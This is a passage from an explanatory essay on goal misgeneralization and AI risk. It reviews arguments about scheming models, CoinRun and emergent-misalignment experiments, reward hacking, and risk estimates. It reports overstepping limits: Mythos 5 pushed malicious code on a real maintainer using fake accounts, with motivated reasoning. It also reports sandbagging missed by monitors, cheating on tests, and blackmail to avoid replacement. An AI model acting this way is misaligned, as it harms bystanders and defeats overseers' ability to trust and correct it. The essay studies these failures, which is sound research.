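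Simplicity can therefore favour either the intended goal or a misgeneralized one. For a network that sees only pixels, "red" may well be simpler than "door", but for a language model that already has the concept of following instructions, following them may be as simple a goal as any other. Where developers know that a proxy is simpler than the intended goal and fits all the training data, the argument makes a misgeneralized goal likely. It doesn't support a general estimate for AI systems, because nobody yet knows how to measure the complexity of their goals in bits.

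Researchers could try to discover these preferences by experiment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. Its agents learn to pursue either one kind of object throughout or two kinds in successive stages. Drawing on psychologists' models of how animals learn associations, the paper proposes that a few hidden variables describe an agent's goals and change predictably during training. If something similar holds for large language models, developers could forecast which goal their planned training would produce, and change the plan if they didn't want that goal.

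### Good scores from a model with other goals

The arguments so far treat the model as something that training shapes. A sufficiently capable model might also understand what is happening to it:

1. The model knows that it is in training and how its scores will affect it.
2. It has a goal that extends beyond the task in hand.
3. It expects good scores to protect that goal or to bring it power later.
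4. So it will score well whatever its goal is, and its scores are no evidence that it shares its developers' goal.

People behave this way too. Job candidates sometimes feign enthusiasm for a company's products to get hired, and politicians sometimes feign concern about an issue to win votes. The conclusion follows easily if the premises are true, so the dispute is about how often all the premises will be true of the same model.

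Carlsmith describes two ways training could produce such a model. The model might acquire a long-term goal, either by accident or because its developers wanted it to work on long projects, and only later understand its situation well enough to scheme. Alternatively, gradient descent might turn a model with a slightly wrong goal into a schemer because that was the easiest way to raise its score. But gradient descent works in small steps, each of which would have to improve the score. The goal of getting round gold things seems closer to the goal of getting gold coins than to a plan for seizing power, so correcting the model's goal may be easier than making it scheme.

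The third premise is also doubtful. Training keeps adjusting a model even after it has learned to behave well whatever its goal. Its scores then no longer depend on that goal, so the goal might drift and not survive training. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme, unless it thought later AIs would want much the same things.

Scheming also takes effort. The model has to work out that playing along will serve its goals, and keep checking whether it has a real chance to act or is being tested. Carlsmith compares this to planning a theft under constant surveillance, where the police stage fake opportunities and control much of what the thief reads. Sabotage would be harder still. A spy on the Manhattan Project could pass as loyal by doing a loyal employee's work, but one who damaged the project also had to hide the damage. If such extra reasoning lowers a model's score,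 training will select against it, and developers can make scheming harder by giving the model less time or by making it reason in text that people can read.

Belrose and Pope doubt that a goal inside a network would lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital system that generates many possible plans for an operation, uses past lawsuits to estimate how likely each plan is to end in one, and chooses the safest. Given enough plans to choose from, the system would end up picking one that exploits flaws in the estimate, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not come up with a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator. This argument is convincing for a system that picks from a list by a crude score, but less so for a model that earns its reward by devising long plans of its own, since scheming requires the same skill.

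Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25%. His figure assumes a model somewhat better than humans, with coherent goals and an understanding of its situation, trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He thinks shorter tasks would reduce the risk, as would training against bad behaviour before the model understands its situation. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The argument shows that good scores from a capable model are weaker evidence than they look, but it doesn't settle which estimate is closer. The probability depends on whether the disadvantages of scheming outweigh any advantage from having so many goals available to gradient descent.

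### Whether a strange goal has to be a dangerous one

A model with the wrong goal won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith discusses this in a more recent essay, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, on how human-like an AI's motives need to be for it to be safe. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their 2025 book that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and that those drives will lead to disaster in a more powerful system.

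Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that future models will have strange motives, though he sees some reasons for doubt. Language models learn human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early, from human writing. When models have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or playing a character. He also complains that pessimists count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy.

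Carlsmith's main argument distinguishes motives about how the world turns out in the long run from motives about actions, such as an aversion to lying. He accepts that if a superintelligence pursued a long-run motive as far as it could, even a small error in that motive might leave a world of almost no value. But he notes that, by the usual argument for AI takeover, even an AI with perfect long-term values would seize power to put them into effect. He would rather build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power at all. Their safety would depend on motives about actions, which he thinks can tolerate more error.

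He illustrates this with an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Suppose an AI that cared about honesty would be safe, partly because it would refuse to lie to gain power. The schmonest AI is then dangerous only if schmonesty differs from honesty in a situation where the AI could take power. Two honest people may also disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases, but we don't infer from their disagreement that one of them will defraud us.

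Carlsmith also draws a comparison with image recognition. Programs that recognize cats make some mistakes no human would make, yet they handle most new photographs well. A slightly wrong concept of a cat would be much more likely to fail if the program had to find the most cat-like image possible. He thinks that refusing to do forbidden things is more like recognizing cats than like that search, because a rule against lying filters the AI's actions and does not require it to seek out the most honest action conceivable.

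Carlsmith rightly points out a central gap in the "alien drives" worry. Even if a model's motives will produce odd behaviour somewhere, they may not produce a grab for power in the situations it actually meets. He also argues that it isn't enough to show that too many functions fit the training data, since this is just as true of the machine learning systems that do generalize well.

He also describes weaknesses in his alternative. An AI that works hard towards a distant result will have an incentive to evade or break any rule that stands in its way. If it is forbidden to lie, it may find a way to gain power without lying. An AI that gives the rule too little weight will break it when the stakes are high, while one that gives it too much may become too cautious to be useful. These problems would arise even if the AI's motives were entirely human.

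Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike those in its training, because it would have so many new options. Carlsmith replies that developers might make a model more capable only while it has no real opportunity to seize power, and then test it at its new level before trusting it with more. Such tests would often reveal strange motives if the model wasn't hiding them. He suggests that a careful examiner could likewise have discovered that early humans did not value genetic fitness for its own sake.

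He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with the research needed for stronger ones, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI whose motives nobody understands. His essay does not show that AI will be safe, but it does show that a strange goal is not nearly certain to lead to catastrophe.

### What these arguments owe to evolution

The arguments from underspecification, counting and scheming do not depend on biology, although writers often explain underspecification with sugar and contraception. The argument from simplicity is more closely connected to biology. To show how pursuing proxies reduces the thinking required, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see any reason not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so might slightly lower its chances of reproducing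 twenty years later. The child is only an illustration, since any system with limited time to think would face the same kind of problem.

In their other discussion of simplicity and evolution, they contrast evolution with the training of language models. Early humans could not learn about genes, so natural selection would have had to build a model of DNA into their brains to make them care about spreading it, whereas a language model can read about what its developers want. This difference undercuts the analogy and also makes the intended goal easier for training to find. It therefore gives skeptics a real argument against the risk, at least where people have described the intended goal well in writing.

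Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book relies on evolution much more heavily in its account of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues object that the book supports this account with an analogy instead of evidence. The objection is too broad if it covers the basic claim that a model may want something unintended, because that claim follows from underspecification. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a powerful AI to have a huge mixture of preferences, at least one of which it can never fully satisfy, so that it will always want more matter and energy. The other arguments don't imply such a mixture, since they are equally consistent with an AI devoted to a single odd version of reward.

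Carlsmith suspects that people expect an AI to end up with many drives, some of them long-term, because humans did. He objects that evolution is very different from AI training, so predicting an AI's motives in detail from the human case requires a much stronger analogy than showing that training can miss its target. Without the human case, the claim that at least one of an AI's drives will be insatiable loses most of its support.

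## What trained models show

Researchers can study inner misalignment without comparing it to evolution, by training a model, putting it in a new situation and watching what it does. But discussions of the results often merge three different findings.

| Finding | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour | the model does something its developers did not want | one clear case |
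| A stable misgeneralized goal | the model competently steers towards the same wrong result in many situations | tests in which rival goals lead to different actions |
| A goal that would lead to catastrophe | the model would seize power or do enormous harm if it could | evidence about how it would act with far more ability and opportunity |

A chatbot that behaves badly by insulting a user may not be pursuing any goal, and an agent can have a stable wrong goal, such as seeking red things, without endangering anyone.

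### An agent that ran past the coin

The red-door maze has a close counterpart in a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and can earn points only by getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10. The computer generated the levels, so their layouts varied widely, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

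The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent like this still picks up some coins just because they lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study that repeated the training, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the success rate might have thought that the agent wanted the coin but sometimes failed to reach it.

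When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the tests, and moving it in more levels helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

The results from a second game were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there. This is probably because an agent still gets rewarded for heading toward the corner when the cheese is nearby, but not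 for running past a coin in the middle of a level.

Another of their experiments resembles the sugar story. An agent in a maze earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had come to treat keys, which had been scarce in training, as worth having for their own sake. Gradient descent produced this result in a single network, without genes or generations, so this kind of error does not require evolution's two levels of learning.

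The CoinRun agent has a good claim to a stable misgeneralized goal. The result held when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, and further tests supported "move right" over "go to the wall" as the description of what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for when it is fair to speak of a goal at all. Let τ be a record of what an agent saw and did in the new situation. The agent has a misgeneralized goal if it earns little reward there and, on average,

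p(τ if the agent is pursuing some reward) > p(τ if it is following a fixed routine)

Even so, it is hard to say exactly what goal the agent had learned. The part of its network that predicted rewards had learned to value a place, while the part that chose moves had learned to move in a particular direction.

These experiments show that gradient descent can produce competent agents with the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose training levels in which an agent could do well by pursuing the wrong goal. Language models learn from much broader data, and their failures have looked different.

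### Bad code and bad character

Jan Betley and colleagues describe one of these failures in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, they judged about 20% of its answers misaligned. Some of these said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

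In a control experiment that helps explain this result, the researchers trained another copy on the same kind of flawed code, but the user asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned. The code was just as insecure, so the difference lay in what it implied about the assistant. Supplying flawed code for a class doesn't suggest malice the way secretly giving it to someone does.

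Later work made the effect easier to produce and suggested a mechanism. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it in 2025 by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues looked inside affected models and found a pattern of activity that also appears when a model processes the words of morally dubious characters. Models behaved worse when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the misalignment.

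It seems that a language model learns many characters from human writing, and that a narrow set of bad examples can push it towards a bad one. The resulting behaviour is clearly unwanted and spreads much further than the training examples would suggest. It is weaker evidence of a stable goal, since the original model trained on flawed code still answered acceptably most of the time. It also did not come from a sound training objective, because Betley and colleagues trained the model to do something harmful.

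### Cheating that spread

Developers would not normally train a model on flawed code, but they may reward bad behaviour by accident. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pretrained model, trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from the company's own training programme. They chose tasks where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, which is reward hacking in its ordinary sense.

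At about the same point in training, the model's behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It became more likely to deceive people and cooperate with malicious users, and its private reasoning sometimes described harmful goals. It also sometimes undermined work meant to make AI safer, although none of this behaviour had been rewarded in training.

Ordinary safety training then fixed only part of the problem. After the researchers rewarded good answers in chat-style conversations, the model behaved well in them but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Someone who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

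Three other measures did help:

- The researchers could prevent the cheating in the first place, and the wider misconduct then did not appear.
- They could make the safety training more varied, so that it included tasks more like the ones where the model misbehaved.
- They could tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It went on cheating in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90%.

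The third measure's success fits the experiment with the computer security class. If the instructions permit a shortcut, taking it is no longer a sign of bad character, so the model is less likely to generalize from it to deceit. The actions and rewards stayed much the same, but the model learned something different from them. Pessimists can say this shows that a score does not determine what a model learns, and skeptics can reply that one line of instructions removed most of the harm.

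The study shows that reward hacking and misgeneralization can be linked, although they are conceptually separate problems. It does not show how often ordinary training would go wrong in this way, because the researchers chose tasks that were open to cheating and gave the model documents about how to cheat.

### Mythos 5 and the UK test

The most serious recent case came from a test of a finished model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, asked several models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

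Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs across all the models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The Record reported that the institute acknowledged its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

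During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. If it sincerely made that mistake, the incident would be weak evidence about its goals. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the mistake was sincere. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then ran the model from the edited summary 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, using a simulator in place of the real internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

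With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also bad. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and in 90% of its answers the model treated this as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Less capable Anthropic models made these errors less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Every clearly invalid argument favoured the conclusion that allowed the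 attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training process.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models.

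They also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
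| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but this was mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to run into them, so a more capable model with the same attitude might succeed. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently with real targets.

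### Whether Mythos 5 had a goal of its own

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which a faulty setup had let its models reach real systems during hacking exercises. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The company found the same biased reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues later described, as well as recklessness in pursuit of a task, but no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise.

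Finishing the task can itself be a misgeneralized goal. Developers want a model to finish its task within the rules. If every training task has a permitted solution, a model with the goal of finishing may score as well as one with the goal of finishing within the rules. The two goals lead to different behavior when no permitted solution exists, just as seeking red things and seeking doors do in the new maze. Anthropic says that before these incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

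But training may have rewarded rule-breaking directly, in which case the fault lies in the training objective. Anthropic investigated and did not trace the rule-breaking to a single cause. Biased reasoning occurred in its reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks did not directly encourage it.

The other models in these incidents behaved differently from Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 realised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it recognised its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. So the evidence for a stable drive to finish the task whatever the consequences is fairly strong for Mythos 5 in hacking exercises, but weaker for AI models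 in general. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their results may not extend beyond such exercises.

Nothing in these incidents shows a goal that would lead to catastrophe. Mythos 5 was trying to get a hidden piece of data, and it did not try to gain lasting power. But a much more capable model that disregarded the people in its way could be very dangerous even if it did not seek power and only aimed to finish its assigned work.

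### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better in the UK simulations, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. Anthropic found a smaller improvement when it reconstructed the incident with the malicious package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of those runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. In Anthropic's runs, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

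Better training is one possible explanation. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced it on a test the training had not covered. If better training is the main cause, the result is good evidence for the skeptics, because developers found a fault and their correction carried over to new cases.

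The other explanation is that newer models are better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its UK runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) calls this the main disagreement between the institute and the company. Both explanations may be partly right, and a fall from 60% to almost nothing would be encouraging even if training caused only half of it.

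The trend does not hold for every developer. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's two previous models. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model also quietly held back on some safety research tasks, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Lesser faults are widespread. All five leading models that UK AISI tested in July 2026 cheated on hacking tasks, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

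Tests before release did not give much warning about Mythos 5. In its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in the UK simulations Mythos 5 later attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran out of room to work in three quarters of its runs, so its true rate may be higher than the measured 8%. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, describes a similar case. A 24-hour round of tests found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared once employees began to use the model.

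### How models behave in ordinary use

Experiments of this kind are designed to find bad behavior, so they are poor evidence of how models usually behave. Barnett and colleagues base much of their argument on ordinary use, in which people rarely catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, even after giving them new tools. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version, without anyone having solved alignment.

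Anthropic's search for further incidents gives some idea of how rare serious misconduct is. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing as severe except one more incident that it had already identified.

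These numbers are reassuring, but they mix very different situations. If a model behaves badly in most situations of one rare type, an overall average will hardly show it. In the UK test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are in place. That is probably right for now, but the rare situations will matter more as people give AI systems longer tasks and check on them less often.

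The way language models behave in ordinary use is strong evidence against some versions of the worry. If training usually produced goals that clashed openly with what people want, users would notice constantly. In the 2023 replication, the CoinRun agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels once the coin could be anywhere, and most of its successes were probably accidents. Language models constantly face new situations and fail far less often, probably because their training covers so much more. Pessimists who expect almost every trained system to have a bad goal therefore have to explain why those goals so rarely show in the systems' behavior.

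### Human failings and alien goals

In the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that resorted to blackmail in tests, chose to let a person die to avoid being replaced in an invented scenario, cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler, flattered their users, or encouraged users' delusions. They argue that this is what we should expect if AI systems have alien drives that only partly overlap with helpfulness.

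Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is a recognisably human failing. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. In their view, the list therefore fits a theory of "human drives" better than a theory of alien drives. They also point out that these behaviours are rare. Finally, they note that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent. If superintelligent humans would be acceptable, Barnett and colleagues see no reason to reject superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans.

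The research on bad code supports them on the main point. The models that became broadly misaligned seem to have taken on a kind of character common in human writing. Mythos 5's excuses also resemble human ones, since people often persuade themselves that a convenient action harms nobody. If models fail in human ways, developers are more likely to predict the failures, and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict looks too strong.

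But the human look of these failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Language models learned to write and reason from human text, so even a model with a strange goal would probably express itself in human terms. And some failures don't look human. The agent that ran straight past the coin did not act as most people who wanted the coin would. Barnett and colleagues accept that models can behave in alien ways when given bizarre inputs designed to break their safeguards, but they argue that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to be surrounded by such inputs. That may be true of inputs from attackers. However, a system that searches very hard for the best way to satisfy some standard can arrive at bizarre cases by itself, as Carlsmith's example of the most cat-like possible image suggests.

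More importantly, a goal can be human-like and still be misaligned. A model that deceives people to protect its position has a goal its developers did not intend, wherever it learned that behavior. Human history contains plenty of ambition and cruelty, which we restrain partly by limiting how much power any one person has. The comparison with superintelligent humans is therefore reassuring only to the extent that those humans' power would be limited.

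### From today's models to stronger ones

Yudkowsky and Soares reply more generally that these models' good behaviour is weak evidence of what they want, because developers trained them repeatedly until they sounded friendly. In their view, what matters is how an AI acts once it is too powerful for anyone to correct, which nobody can observe beforehand.

An example shows how much this reply establishes. Suppose that 60 out of 100 models have the goal their developers intended. Another 30 have a wrong goal that ordinary use would reveal nine times out of ten, and the last 10 have a wrong goal that doesn't affect their behavior until they have real power. Ordinary use exposes 27 of the 30. Of the 73 models that still look fine, 13 have a wrong goal, so the chance of a wrong goal has fallen from 40% to 18%. But the chance of a wrong goal that stays hidden until the model has real power has risen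 slightly, from 10% to 14%.

Good behaviour should therefore lower anyone's overall estimate of the risk of misalignment, but it isn't evidence against hidden goals that would produce the same behaviour. How reassuring it is depends on how common such goals were to begin with, and observing ordinary use can't settle that.

The reply also applies to the pessimists' own evidence, because if the kindness of current models reveals little about a superintelligence, their blackmail and cheating reveal little too. Barnett and colleagues complain that a theory can't be tested if it only makes predictions about future superintelligent systems. This is a fair complaint against anyone who counts every failure as support and dismisses every success as pretence. It has less force against the narrower claim that training can produce unintended goals, which the CoinRun experiments tested and confirmed.

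Barnett and colleagues also deny that a sharp line will separate systems too weak to resist correction from systems too strong to correct. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in this middle range, where problems will appear and developers can fix them. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view. Mythos 5 could cause serious trouble but was far too weak to cause a catastrophe. Researchers caught it, studied it and published their findings, and the company's next models behaved better in simulations.

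But gradual progress helps only if tests remain informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has examined Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have detected any coherent misaligned goal in Mythos Preview. That argument gets harder to make when models recognise tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their main reconstruction of the UK incident because it so often recognised that the environment was simulated. They are now trying to build more realistic simulations.

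## Risk estimates from people who reject the analogy

Several people who think evolution is a poor guide to AI have published estimates of the danger. They include Pope, Belrose, Christiano, MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Who | When | What the number measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | 2023 | "doom", which he does not define | about 5% |
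| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover at any time | 22% |
| Belrose and Pope | late 2023 | AI catastrophe (extinction or takeover) | 1% |
| MacAskill | 2025 | AI takeover | 1% to 40% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | January 2026 | misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | nearer 10% than 1% |

None of these numbers measures how often training produces a misgeneralized goal. A model can have such a goal and do little harm, and an AI could seize power because somebody told it to.

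### Five steps to 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog comes closest to giving a separate figure for training, because he multiplies five estimates. Each is the chance that one safeguard prevents disaster, given that the earlier ones failed.

| What might prevent disaster | Chance | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| ordinary training causes no catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 27% |
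| researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| people shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| a superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

So he gives a 30% chance that a superintelligence built with roughly current methods would be catastrophically misaligned, more than ten times his final figure. The 30% includes catastrophes caused by a faulty training objective as well as those caused by misgeneralized goals.

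In his review, he first put the odds at one in fifty and has since revised them to one in forty. In January 2026 he became more pessimistic about the last step after learning that a personal computer could probably run an AI model.

He rejects the evolution analogy at the second step. He bases his 70% on the friendliness of current models, developers' ability to punish harmful behaviour directly, and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He says this reasoning has never shown a model seriously considering a takeover, even though current models are not clever enough to hide such thoughts. Yudkowsky and Soares think ordinary training has almost no chance of producing a safe superintelligence. If he agreed with them on that step and kept his other figures, his total would be 8.6%, so his disagreement about training lowers his estimate by a factor of about three. The other four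 steps account for the rest of the reduction.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objects that this kind of calculation can make almost anything look unlikely, because people tend to choose middling figures for each step and adjust too little for the failure of earlier ones. By the third step, ordinary training has already failed, which suggests that alignment is hard. Bentham's Bulldog still gives researchers a 70% chance of success, partly because of reinforcement learning and varied training environments, the same methods that have already failed by that point. If that chance were 20%, his total risk estimate would be 6.9%. He replies that he did allow for the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things must all go wrong. Harms has the better argument about the third step, because the reasons for that estimate overlap heavily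 with the reasons for the second.

Harms also points out that Bentham's Bulldog uses the differences from evolution to answer an argument that doesn't involve evolution. In that argument, as in the red-door problem, people train an AI to paint a barn red, and it might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Most of the differences that Bentham's Bulldog lists are irrelevant to the barn example, but it does matter that developers can deliberately train the AI in many different situations.

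### What supports the lowest estimates

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope writes that we learn "roughly nothing" from evolution about how hard alignment is, so his 5% risk estimate must rest on other considerations. One is that AI developers are likely to build only a narrow range of minds. Pope argues that few learning methods work well, that the successful ones resemble the brain's, and that most training data comes from human writing. He is responding to Yudkowsky's picture of all possible minds as a giant sphere with humans in one tiny corner. Pope also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. He takes this as a sign that similar training produces similar networks.

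This is a good reason to doubt that an AI's mind will be utterly alien, but a weaker reason to doubt that its goals will misgeneralize, because even a narrow range of minds can include both an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things.

Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He lists eleven exotic approaches researchers have tried, such as networks that edit their own parameters, and says that most work poorly and that those that succeed usually fit well with existing safety training. Anthropic turned one of the eleven, in which a model rewrites its own training data, into an alignment method. Pope expects the remaining difficulties to be ordinary engineering problems.

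Later in 2023, Belrose and Pope called AI catastrophe "a tail risk worth considering" and put it at 1%. They argued that developers can adjust every parameter and can repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point, neither of which is possible with a human brain. They also expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. Pope later added that human values are easy for a model to learn, so an AI should become aligned before it can destroy civilization. Pope may not have changed his mind between the 5% and 1% estimates, since he gave the second jointly with Belrose and it may describe a different event.

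### Danger from competition and misuse

Byrnes replied on 1 December 2023 in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He gives no number of his own, but he thinks nobody who considers the question carefully and fairly could put the chance of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1%.

He first assumes, for the sake of argument, that controlling AI has an easy technical solution. He would still consider a takeover likely, because some people would not use the solution. A person who badly wants to make money or win a war might build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others might think it wrong to create an obedient AI, trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or simply want to see what happens. The outcome would depend on regulation and on whether well-controlled AI systems could defend the world against the others.

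Byrnes may be right about all this, but it is not evidence for misgeneralized goals. If an owner wants an AI to make money by any means, and it does, the AI has the goal its owner intended. Someone could accept this part of his argument and still believe that training always works perfectly.

Other estimates also include a large share of risk that doesn't come from training. Bentham's Bulldog gives about an 8% chance that AI will lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some way other than misalignment, three times his figure for misalignment. A member of the optimists' online group who commented on Byrnes's essay first gave a figure below 5%, then one of about 20% a year later. By then the commenter was slightly more hopeful about the technical problem, but the new figure reflected greater uncertainty about how people would govern AI. It also covered outcomes such as permanent totalitarian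 rule as well as extinction.

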